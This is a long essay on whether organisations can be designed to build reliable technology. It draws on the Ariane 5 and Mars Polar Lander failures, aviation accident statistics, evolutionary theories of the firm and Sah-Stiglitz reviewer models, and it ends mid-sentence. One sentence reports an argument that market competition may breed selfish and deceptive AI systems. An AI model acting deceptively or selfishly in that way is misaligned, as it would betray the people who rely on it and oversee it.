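# Can institutions be designed to produce reliable technology? The record of armies, corporations and laboratories

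## What would it mean for an institution to produce reliable systems?

How often a complex machine fails depends partly on the organisation that builds and runs it. Some organisations have built and run aircraft, reactors or warships for decades with very few serious failures, while others, often with equally able staff, have produced disasters. Engineers have looked for the reasons in designs and tests, while sociologists have looked in rules, incentives and habits of work. Much of the systematic work on safety dates from after the Second World War. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) recounts how nuclear power, civil aviation, the chemical industry and the American military then faced different publics and dangers, and developed very different approaches to safety.

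An *institution* is a lasting arrangement of rules, roles and incentives, such as a company, a navy, a market or a regulator. Whether people can design one that produces reliable machines depends partly on what "reliable" means, because engineers use the word more narrowly than most people do.

### Reliability, safety and robustness

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what is required of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. *Robustness* is the ability to keep working correctly in conditions the designers did not plan or test for.

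Huang and Safie, who worked at a rocket-engine maker and at NASA, use ice cream to distinguish reliability from safety in *Addressing Uniqueness and Unison of Reliability and Safety for a Better Integration*. An ice cream is reliable if its flavour, colour and nutrients match the specification every time, but checking the flavour won't show whether it is toxic. They also compare launch vehicles. A vehicle with a single engine has fewer parts to fail, while one with several engines that can lose one and keep flying is probably safer for the crew. The distinction is less clear in this case, since a vehicle that can lose an engine may also complete more of its missions.

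*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) gives an extreme example of the difference between reliability and safety, a crashed computer system, which has minimal reliability and maximal safety. The crashed system is safe only if nothing dangerous depends on it. On the first flight of Ariane 5, the rocket's inertial reference computers shut down after a software error, and the rocket veered off course and was destroyed.

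On 4 June 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine kept running in flight, although it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. According to an account of the findings at Universität Bielefeld, Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A value that depended on this velocity grew too large for the software to convert from one number format to another. The specification called for the processor to shut down after any such error, and it did. The backup unit ran identical software and stopped at almost the same moment.

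The software was reliable on Ariane 4's trajectory but not robust to Ariane 5's faster one. Even on the day of the explosion, it met its written specification, which left out the Ariane 5 trajectory. Reliability is always relative to a requirement that someone has to write.

Whether the flight was also unsafe depends on which losses count. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* records that the self-destruct mechanism triggered correctly and that debris fell over about 12 square kilometres of mostly mangrove swamp and savanna. If safety concerns only people, the rocket failed about as safely as it could have. But NASA also counts destroyed property and a lost mission as safety losses, and by that definition the flight was clearly unsafe.

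Care in each department does not guarantee a safe system either. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. Following its specification, the software interpreted these signals as a touchdown and cut the engines too early. The legs and software both performed correctly, but the designers had failed to account for the interaction between them.

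Writers on AI often use the word more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use reliability as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They deliberately leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%. This is also a good reason to keep the narrower terms distinct.

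### Failures per hour, per use and per year

Engineers usually measure failure rates per hour of operation, per use, or per machine per year. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) has enough data to convert between these units. In 2025 the large commercial jets it covers had 36 accidents in 33.1 million departures and 78.3 million flight-hours, with 30,660 aircraft in the fleet.

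- Per hour: 36 ÷ 78.3 million gives 0.46 accidents per million flight-hours.
- Per use: the average flight lasted 78.3 ÷ 33.1 = 2.37 hours, and 0.46 × 2.37 gives 1.09 accidents per million flights.
- Per year: the average aircraft made about 1,080 flights, and 1.09 per million × 1,080 gives roughly 1.2 accidents per thousand aircraft per year.

All three figures describe the same record, though one accident in 2.2 million hours sounds much better than one in 850 aircraft-years. The yearly figure is the roughest because Boeing's fleet count includes aircraft in temporary storage.

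The choice of unit can also change which airline looks safer. If two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one flies one-hour hops and the other ten-hour crossings, the long-haul airline appears ten times safer per hour. Boeing divides by departures because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with hours, which makes sense when many of them are tail strikes and collisions on the ground. Flights since 1959 have averaged just under two hours, but they have grown longer, so a per-hour comparison with the past would show some improvement that came only from longer trips.

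Equipment that is mostly idle, such as a reactor's shutdown system, needs another measure, the probability that it fails when it is needed. For repairable systems, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) distinguishes the mean time to a failure from availability, the probability that the system is working at a given moment. A server that crashes once a day and restarts within a second has excellent availability but a mean time to failure of only about a day.

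The field's most famous number, one catastrophic failure per billion hours, comes from a rule for commercial aircraft, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Under the rule, no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Together, those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, and the upper end gives roughly one failure per billion hours. That rate is far too low to establish by testing alone.

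Boeing's list for 2025, by comparison, has three fatal accidents, or about 38 per billion hours. The gap does not prove that manufacturers missed the target, because the target concerns only the aircraft itself, while the accident record is also affected by crews, controllers, airports and other aircraft. One of the three accidents was a collision with an army helicopter, and in another the aircraft left the runway and struck a ground vehicle.

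### Producers and operators

A *producer* designs and builds a system, and an *operator* runs it. Boeing and Airbus are producers, and airlines are operators. Some organisations are both, including the companies that train AI models and run them for customers.

Most research on safe organisations concerns operators. The best-known school of it, the study of "high-reliability organisations", rests according to Dulac and colleagues on two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the management of utility grids, and fire-fighting teams. These organisations ran stable technology that they understood thoroughly. In the words of the school's own researchers, their people "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The Space Shuttle was a different sort of problem. At any time it had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each permitting flight with a potential problem unresolved,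 for a set of just over 4,000 critical components. Much of the danger lay in engineering decisions that people had to make without full knowledge, which is the normal condition of a producer working on something new. (Dulac and colleagues are rivals of the school and have a method of their own to recommend, but its choice of cases is a matter of record.)

Researchers probably studied operators because they are easier to observe. A carrier lands aircraft all day, and anyone the navy allows aboard can watch. A design office may spend ten years working in private on one product, and its mistakes may take another ten to appear. Yet the producer's mistakes spread further, because a pilot's slip endangers one flight while a design error is repeated in every copy. On Ariane 5, the error was in the backup system as well.

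A machine is reliable if it keeps working, and an institution is reliable if it keeps producing such machines across different products, after the original team has left and in years when money is short. One good machine may be the result of skill or luck, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. Suppose that each design a company attempts has an even chance of being sound. Among a hundred such companies, about a dozen will get their first three designs right and very likely gain a reputation for excellence.

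The organisations behind Ariane had a guidance unit that worked on one rocket and caused the loss of the next. Yet the Inquiry Board found that the programme's documents showed high-quality engineering work.

### What counts as evidence

Roberts, one of the founders of research on high-reliability organisations, proposed that an organisation qualifies as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation would pass this test, since one can imagine a disaster at every second of the working day. They propose using accident rates for a particular activity over a common period instead. They also say that aircraft carrier landings, a favourite example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate, though they give no figure.

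A rate is only as good as its definitions, even in aviation, which probably keeps better accident statistics than any other industry. Boeing, the airlines' trade association IATA (2026), and the United Nations aviation agency ICAO each published an accident count for 2025, with ICAO's appearing in July 2026.

| Source | Accidents | Flights (millions) | Accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
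|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 36 | 33.1 | 1.09 | 3 | 67 on board, 16 others |
| IATA | 51 | 38.7 | 1.32 | 8 | 394 on board |
| ICAO | 85 | 38 | 2.2 | 4 | 387 |

Boeing counts only accidents involving jets above about 27 tonnes, and excludes jets made in China, the Soviet Union or its successor states. It also leaves out the worst crash of 2025, Air India 171, in which 241 people on board died, because investigators have not yet determined the cause. IATA includes turboprops, but counts an accident only if it caused a death or costly structural damage. ICAO covers scheduled flights only. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) uses broader criteria still and gives an average of 110.2 airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, fatal accidents fell from ten to four in ICAO's count but rose from seven to eight in IATA's.

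The figures are still useful, but a fair comparison has to fix its definition first and stay within one series. Even within one series, what counts as an accident can change over time. IATA has not adjusted its damage threshold of one million dollars for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now meet it, and the real improvement is somewhat larger than the published one.

Evidence with a comparison group is far better than evidence without one. Airlines on the register of IATA's operational safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. But airlines do not join the register at random. Those on it may well have more money, newer aircraft and better airports, any of which could account for part of the gap, so the comparison does not show what would happen if an unaudited airline signed up.

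Reliability is also hard to measure when failures are rare, because a few events can change the rate sharply. Africa's accident rate fell by about a third in a year, from 12.13 to 7.86 per million flights, when the number of accidents fell from eleven to seven. A difference of four accidents is too small to support a theory of institutions.

Failures also need to be counted as carefully as successes, but they seldom are. IATA reports that states completed only 63% of the accident investigation reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. In Africa the share was 19%. If more than a third of reports are missing or late in an industry where a treaty requires them, the records of firms and laboratories with no such duty deserve more suspicion.

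Choosing cases requires the same care. Someone who studies only admired survivors will mistake habits like those of the lucky dozen in the example above for causes of success. Studying only disasters leads to the opposite error. An investigator who looked only at the losses of the Shuttles Challenger and Columbia would find thousands of waivers and might conclude that they caused the losses, without seeing that the waivers were also in force on the flights that returned safely. The waivers may have raised the risk, but estimating by how much would require a comparison with the successful flights or with a similar programme that allowed fewer waivers.

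### Armies, corporations and laboratories

Most of the historical record comes from armies, corporations and laboratories, which work under different pressures. An army serves a state, and in peacetime it can be patient. Dulac and colleagues note that a navy can slow down flight operations or keep a nuclear submarine in port until it has met its safety goals. In war the mission takes priority, and a weapon's hidden fault may go unnoticed for years until a battle exposes it. Those harmed are then the army's own soldiers or bystanders, as when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

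Corporations answer to customers and owners. They learn of a common fault within weeks, through complaints and lost sales. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses may go unnoticed until thousands of copies are in service. When it injures someone, the company loses money only later, if a court, a regulator or the market penalizes it.

A laboratory serves its funders and other scientists. A wrong result can stand for a month or a generation before someone repeats the experiment, and most of the harm is other people's wasted work. In a physical accident, the neighbours share the harm, though they had no say in the experiment. Staff notice an explosion at once but can miss a leak for weeks.

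## Have organisations and markets evolved to solve problems?

Nobody designed the aviation industry as a whole, or the market that supplies it with aluminium. Companies tried things, some went bankrupt, and others copied the survivors. Several economists and sociologists have argued that this process solves many of the problems a designer would otherwise have to solve. If that holds for reliability too, there may be little need to design reliable institutions, because competition will already have removed the unreliable ones.

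### Prices and local knowledge

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the classic account of how a market can solve a problem that none of its members understands. Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts can hold, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a central planner, because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices most of what he needs to know about how his plans fit with everyone else's.

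Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users who have never heard of the mine use less tin or switch to substitutes, the substitutes rise in price too, and the adjustment spreads. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without being told to, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

Much of what people know about hazards is local in the same way. A mechanic may know that one valve sticks in cold weather, and Hayek's argument is a good reason to let the mechanic stop the machine. But no price conveys that knowledge to anyone else. The price of tin moves because everyone who needs tin bids for it, and hidden faults are not traded. Insurers do price hazards, but they usually need a history of claims, which a new kind of machine lacks.

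In explaining how hard firms must struggle to keep costs down, Hayek also remarked that engineers constantly ask to work without having to think about money. He took this as evidence of how much costs affect their daily work. Someone worried about safety might find that influence less reassuring.

### Selection without foresight

Hayek's argument is about how existing firms coordinate, and doesn't explain how firms become good at what they do. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed an explanation that requires no foresight. He argued that the usual assumption that firms maximise profit gives a firm no guidance under uncertainty, because each course of action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. But firms still make profits or losses, and those that make losses disappear.

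Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might well call them wise. In his more practical example, wages rise and every businessman says, truthfully, that he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that happen to employ fewer people for their capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of workers to capital falls much as if every firm had adjusted.

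To show how luck alone can produce long survival, Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. So we can't infer anything about a company's management from its having lasted a hundred years unless we know how many companies started out and what risks they took.

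He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts. Markets may therefore fail to reward caution with new technologies, whose risks people often understand least.

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, developed this idea into a theory of the firm with simulation models, and named Alchian among their predecessors. In their theory, routines act like genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as setting prices or inspecting a weld. Firms mostly do today what they did yesterday, and a routine can outlast the people who carry it out. When a profitable firm expands, its routines govern a larger share of the industry, so selection can act on routines even if firms never reproduce.

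### Does selection favour reliable organisations?

In their 1984 theory of structural inertia, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations survive partly because they perform consistently and can account for how they work. As Kelly and Amburgey (1991) summarise the theory, reliability and accountability both require a structure that stays stable over time, which organisations achieve by formalising their goals and standardising their routines. A clinic, for example, can defend itself by showing that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. But a stable structure is hard to change. This inertia grows with an organisation's age and size, and trying to change the organisation's core raises its risk of failure.

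Selection favours consistent organisations, and slowness to change is a by-product of that consistency. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived a formal version of this argument, in which the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time. The effect is stronger where structures are more intricate and opaque, which is a fair description of most organisations that build rockets or run reactors. The result is a theorem, so it applies to real organisations only as far as its assumptions hold.

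The theory is plausible for everyday performance, since passengers will abandon an airline that cancels one flight in five. However, by "reliability" Hannan and Freeman mostly mean consistent performance, and an organisation can consistently produce the same flaw. Inertia also helps only while conditions stay the same. It can benefit an operator of stable, familiar technology for decades, but a producer of new designs may keep old habits that have become harmful, as happened when Ariane 4's guidance software was reused in Ariane 5.

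### The Price equation

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, objects to the whole comparison with evolution. He grants that firms compete, occasionally spin off new firms and sometimes die. He denies that this is enough, and argues from the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is some trait, such as height or the number of safety inspectors, and z̄ is its average. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Under this equation, the average trait changes from one generation to the next by the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, so if taller animals have more young, average height goes up.

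This short form holds only if offspring resemble their parents. Otherwise the equation needs a second term, E(w × d), where d is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's and E denotes the average. Suppose firms with many inspectors produce more spin-offs, but every spin-off hires the industry's average number of inspectors. The second term then cancels the first, and the average number of inspectors stays the same, however strongly competition favours inspectors.

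Yudkowsky lists what a population needs before selection can build anything complicated:

- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their traits
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a persistent correlation between traits and reproduction
- faithful inheritance over many generations
- frequent births that renew a large part of the population
- many repetitions of all this

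Firms vary, and some do much better than others, but what they mainly lack is the reliable inheritance and the many generations that cumulative selection needs. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations and still be there for the next useful gene to build on. A corporation's character depends heavily on its senior people, who cannot be copied when it founds a subsidiary. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. Even with perfect copying, he reckons, corporations would have had at most ten generations so far.

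Bankruptcy does remove incompetent firms. Yudkowsky compares this to the way stars that burn out early are less likely to still be in the sky. Nobody expects stars to contain intricate machinery for making them last, because long-lived stars do not pass on whatever made them long-lived.

Yudkowsky also makes the argument in terms of information. If bankruptcy removes half of a group of firms, it supplies one bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no answer. If it removes all but one firm in a thousand, it supplies about ten. He supposes that a complex feature of a corporation takes hundreds of bits to specify, so nearly all of the specification must have come from the people who designed it. These bit counts are rough guesses, but the gap is so wide that better ones would probably not change the conclusion that features such as an inspection regime for submarine welds exist because people worked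 them out.

Two properties of the equation are particularly discouraging for safety. First, fitness is relative, so a trait that helps all competitors equally does not spread, even if it saves the species from extinction. The industrial equivalent might be a reactor operator whose care prevents an accident that would have closed every reactor in the country. Its careless rivals would benefit as much as it does without paying for the care. Second, the equation depends on covariance rather than correlation, so a trait may predict fitness almost perfectly and still barely spread if the differences in fitness are tiny.

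### Copying between firms

Good practices spread between firms without any firm reproducing. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, and Alchian had anticipated it in 1950, when he called imitation the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms copy what visibly successful firms have in common. Some copy badly and accidentally find something better, so imitation also produces variation. This considerably weakens the argument from generations, because a routine can pass through several firms in a few years.

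Imitation may not be a good way to spread reliable practices. A second reader replied to the first by citing the history of statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others tried to introduce into American manufacturing from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. By this reader's account, few companies had adopted the methods even after the United States created a national quality award in 1987. A blog comment is weak evidence, but the difficulty seems real, because outsiders can't easily tell which of a successful firm's habits made it successful. They may copy its office layout, for example, and overlook its testing.

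Selection among firms is also imperfect. *Myopia of Selection* models organisations that are still adapting, and points out that a stable routine does not imply stable performance. A firm with a good way of searching for improvements may be doing badly this year, which limits how well competition can remove the firms that are really worse. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* adds that foundings, failures and internal changes all take time, so the firms in existence at any moment may be far from the mix that selection would eventually produce.

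On balance, Yudkowsky seems right about complex features and his critics right about simple ones. But simple changes can matter a great deal. Another comment under his post describes self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them from multiplying. A single machine whose circuit didn't work could overrun the rest without any complex adaptation. Similarly, competition could be too weak to build a good testing department but strong enough to get rid of one, because abolishing it takes a single decision and the savings appear in the next accounts.

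### Rare disasters

A hypothetical example shows how weakly selection acts against firms that risk rare disasters. An industry starts out divided equally between careful and careless firms. The careless firms skip some tests and grow two percentage points a year faster. Each year, a careless firm has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a ruinous accident, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a careful firm. No new firms replace those that fail.

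| After | Careless firms surviving | Careful firms surviving | Size of a careless survivor (careful = 1) | Careless share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99.0% | 99.9% | 1.22 | 55% |
| 50 years | 95.1% | 99.5% | 2.69 | 72% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | 99.0% | 7.24 | 87% |

The careless firms take over the industry even though they are ten times as likely to destroy themselves. In the Price equation, with growth as fitness and carelessness as the trait, their share rises by 0.473 percentage points in the first year. It would rise by 0.495 points if they were as safe as the careful firms, so the tenfold difference in danger reduces that rise by about 0.02 points. For selection to favour care, careless firms would have to be ruined about once every 50 years.

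Imitation probably makes this worse. An ambitious manager can see every year that the careless firms are growing faster, but the accidents are much harder to see. With a hundred firms of each kind, there is about a one-in-three chance that no firm in either group is ruined in a given decade.

The example also assumes that the accident destroys the firm, but many accidents don't. Suppose instead that the accident shrinks the firm by a twentieth and the neighbours bear the rest of the damage. The extra accidents then slow the careless firms' growth by an average of 0.0045 percentage points a year, far less than the two points they gain. That figure is the same whether the neighbours have a few windows broken or are killed, because their losses don't affect the firm's growth unless a court, a regulator or angry customers make it pay.

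Much depends on the two-point advantage. Testing also catches ordinary faults, and if it saves more in repairs and returned goods than it costs, the careful firms grow faster and win. Competition should be fairly good at removing faults that customers meet every week. But a firm could handle those faults very well and still neglect the ones that appear once in a thousand years.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) is more optimistic about markets. He and his colleague Simon Friederich are replying to an argument that competition between companies will breed selfish and deceptive AI systems. He accepts that AI products meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in survival that depend on traits. But dog breeding also meets these conditions, and dog breeders select for tameness. He argues that markets are closer to dog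 breeding than to natural selection in the wild, because customers decide which products succeed. Air travel, for example, is fiercely competitive and has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed serious failures in its security.

In the example above, this would mean that careless firms lose customers and never gain their two points. The objection is surely partly right about aviation, because crashes are public and frightening. But breeders can select against biting because they see which dogs bite, whereas passengers would struggle to tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 one by looking at the accident record.

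Boudry's other example, nuclear power, suggests that regulation can work where market selection is too slow. He attributes the industry's growing safety mainly to public fear of radiation, and complains that the resulting regulations have become excessive. Electricity customers do not usually choose which reactor supplies them, so this fear must have worked largely through politics. Regulation is also a kind of selection, but the regulator has to be designed. It can examine a plant before it has an accident and act on differences in risk that would take centuries to show up in bankruptcies.

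### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some writers go further than the economists and call corporations or whole societies superintelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing system. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, as people think better than other animals.

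AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, applies these categories to corporations and finds that they come closest to collective superintelligence, though Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than today's groups. Corporations can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work divides into pieces small enough for one person. They lack the other two forms, speed and quality. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered Einstein's theory of general relativity.

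Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that people cannot do alone (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*). He sees artificial superintelligence as another way to map and extend human relationships. He thinks machines become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps a system stable. Hayek's market would fit Weyl's description of superintelligence well, since it can allocate tin in a way that no single person could have worked out.

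Part of this disagreement is about words. If superintelligence means doing what no individual can do, then any shipyard qualifies, and the term no longer marks out anything unusual. In Bostrom's stricter sense, corporations fall short in ways that matter for reliability. They get through enormous amounts of work, but each decision still has to pass through people who read and think at human speed. And if nobody in a design review can recognise a flaw, adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help. A reader of the AISafety.info article objected that sufficiently clever organisation might let many ordinary minds imitate a greater one. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, although the physicists suggest it would be hard. (How much groups gain over their members in experiments is a separate question.)

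The Mars Polar Lander shows the difficulty on a small scale. No engineer could have built the spacecraft alone, so its makers divided it into pieces that people could manage. But they missed a problem in how the pieces worked together, the fatal misreading of the leg signals. That error is simple enough to explain in a sentence, and one well-informed person might have caught it.

One of Weyl's own examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement. Factories gave workers carefully selected information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own steps. Weyl pointed out that no company can teach every line worker everything about a car, so managers have to guess which information matters most.

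## When does a group do better than its members?

An organisation that builds complicated machines has to combine many partial judgements into single decisions. An engineer may think a weld is sound while an inspector has doubts and a manager wants to ship, but the part must either go into the machine or stay out. The organisation's *decision architecture* is the set of rules about who reviews a proposal, in what order, and whose approval it needs. The same group can decide more accurately than any of its members under one architecture and less accurately under another.

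### Reviewers in series and in parallel

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives the simplest model of when a group does better than its members. An organisation receives proposals, some good and some bad. A reviewer approves a good one with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. Reviewers tell each other only "yes" or "no", and they make their mistakes independently. Sah and Stiglitz had business projects in mind, but a proposal could also be a change to a reactor's cooling system, where "good" would mean that the change is sound.

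Suppose each of two reviewers approves a proposal with probability p. If they work in series, both must approve, and the proposal passes with probability p². If they work in parallel, either can approve, so the proposal fails only if both reject it and passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p).

Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve a proposal (review in series), they accept 64% of the good ones and 9% of the bad. If approval from either is enough (review in parallel), they accept 96% of the good ones and 51% of the bad.

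The two arrangements lead to different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Series review rejects these split cases and parallel review accepts them, so parallel review is better only if the split cases are worth accepting on average. Here the reviewers split over 32% of good proposals and 42% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, and a bad one costs as much as a good one earns, accepting the split cases loses money, so series review is better. When good and bad proposals are balanced in this way, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) gives a test: parallel review is better if p₁ + p₂ is below 1, meaning that reviewers reject good proposals more often than they accept bad ones.

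They thought the conditions that favour parallel review were more plausible, which is reasonable for inventions. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) recalls that almost every major office-equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying. Xerox saw one, and one acceptance was enough. The same second chances do harm when a proposal is dangerous. If ten firms independently consider a hazardous product and each has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%.

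The number of approvals a committee should require also depends on how bad it is to accept a bad proposal or reject a good one. If reviewers judge independently, and each approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, each approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. As Sah explains, the committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which the expected gain from accepting a proposal is positive.

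- If a bad proposal costs as much as a good one earns, four approvals are enough.
- If it costs a hundred times as much, the committee needs six.
- If it costs a thousand times as much, even seven approvals leave the odds slightly too low, and the committee should reject everything or find better reviewers.

The six-out-of-seven rule accepts only about 0.4% of bad proposals, but it also rejects 42% of good ones. An organisation that guards against disasters will probably frustrate many people with sound ideas, and their complaints aren't evidence that it is working badly.

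### Perfect decisions from imperfect reviewers

Series review loses good proposals and parallel review lets in bad ones, but a mixture can improve on a single reviewer in both respects. Sah and Stiglitz consider m separate chains, each with n reviewers in series, and accept a proposal if any chain approves it. One chain approves with probability pⁿ. All m chains reject with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ, so the organisation accepts with probability

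1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ

With two chains of two reviewers, good proposals pass with probability 1 − (1 − 0.64)² = 0.87, and bad ones with probability 1 − (1 − 0.09)² = 0.17. Both figures are better than a single reviewer's. The organisation can then treat each group of four as one reviewer and arrange four such groups in the same way, which takes 16 people, or 64 if it repeats the step once more.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
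|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 2 | 64% | 9% |
| Either may approve | 2 | 96% | 51% |
| Two chains of two | 4 | 87% | 17% |
| The same, nested once | 16 | 94% | 6% |
| The same, nested twice | 64 | 98.7% | 0.7% |

The two-by-two scheme improves both of a group's acceptance rates only if p₁ is above 0.618 and p₂ is below it. The scheme leaves an acceptance rate p unchanged when 1 − (1 − p²)² = p, which rearranges to p(p − 1)(p² + p − 1) = 0. The only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.618. The scheme raises acceptance rates above this value and lowers those below it.

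Strict reviewers who approve 55% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones fail this test. Two chains of two would accept only 51% of the good proposals, and with further nesting the organisation would approve almost nothing. These reviewers need the reverse arrangement, in which both pairs must approve but one member's approval is enough for each pair. That moves the dividing line to 0.382, between the reviewers' two approval rates, and the group then accepts 64% of good proposals and 13% of bad ones. Copying another organisation's review process could therefore make decisions worse if the reviewers approve proposals at different rates.

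Sah and Stiglitz conclude that enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could make perfect decisions however fallible each one was, as long as their judgements were better than random. In their view, only the cost of adding reviewers prevents this. Each extra layer takes many more people and removes fewer errors than the one before.

Engineers had reached a similar conclusion about machines about thirty years earlier. In 1952, von Neumann lectured on how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail (*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, 1956). A simple version of his approach uses three identical modules and a component that passes on the majority output. Moore and Shannon studied the same problem for relays, the electrically operated switches then common in telephone exchanges (*Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*,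 1956).

The component that counts the votes can fail too. In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk examined the effect of imperfect voting circuits. If three modules each work 90% of the time and the voting circuit never fails, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if the voting circuit works only 92% of the time, the system is right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than one module alone. A committee has the same problem if its chair sometimes misreports the result.

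Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that a plain committee, without nesting, also approaches perfection as it grows, as long as the share of approvals it requires lies between p₂ and p₁. With the reviewers in the table, a committee of 64 that requires 36 approvals would get fewer than two proposals in 100,000 wrong, far fewer than the nested scheme with the same number of people. But all 64 members review every proposal, while the nested scheme can stop as soon as the outcome is settled and needs about twelve reviews for an average proposal.

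Sah later weakened the claim that only cost prevents perfect decisions. People also lose nuances when they pass on a judgement, and they contaminate each other's opinions, so perfect decisions might be impossible even if reviewers worked for nothing.

A group error rate of two in 100,000 should look suspicious when each reviewer is wrong a quarter of the time. No real committee seems to perform that well. The most likely problem is the assumption that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

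### Shared blind spots

Suppose 5% of bad proposals have a flaw that no reviewer can see, perhaps because the reviewers all learned from the same textbook. Every reviewer approves these proposals and judges the other 95% as before. The sixteen-person scheme now accepts 10.5% of bad proposals instead of 6%, and the 64-person scheme accepts 5.6% instead of 0.7%. Adding more reviewers with the same training cannot bring the figure below 5%.

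Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several supposedly separate parts or checks at once. Such failures limit the benefit of all *redundancy*, the practice of having more than one part, person or check that can do the same job. Ariane 5's two guidance units failed together because they ran the same software.

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the backup software. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and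 Leveson accepted each program once it had passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more alongside a reference program that had already passed several million.

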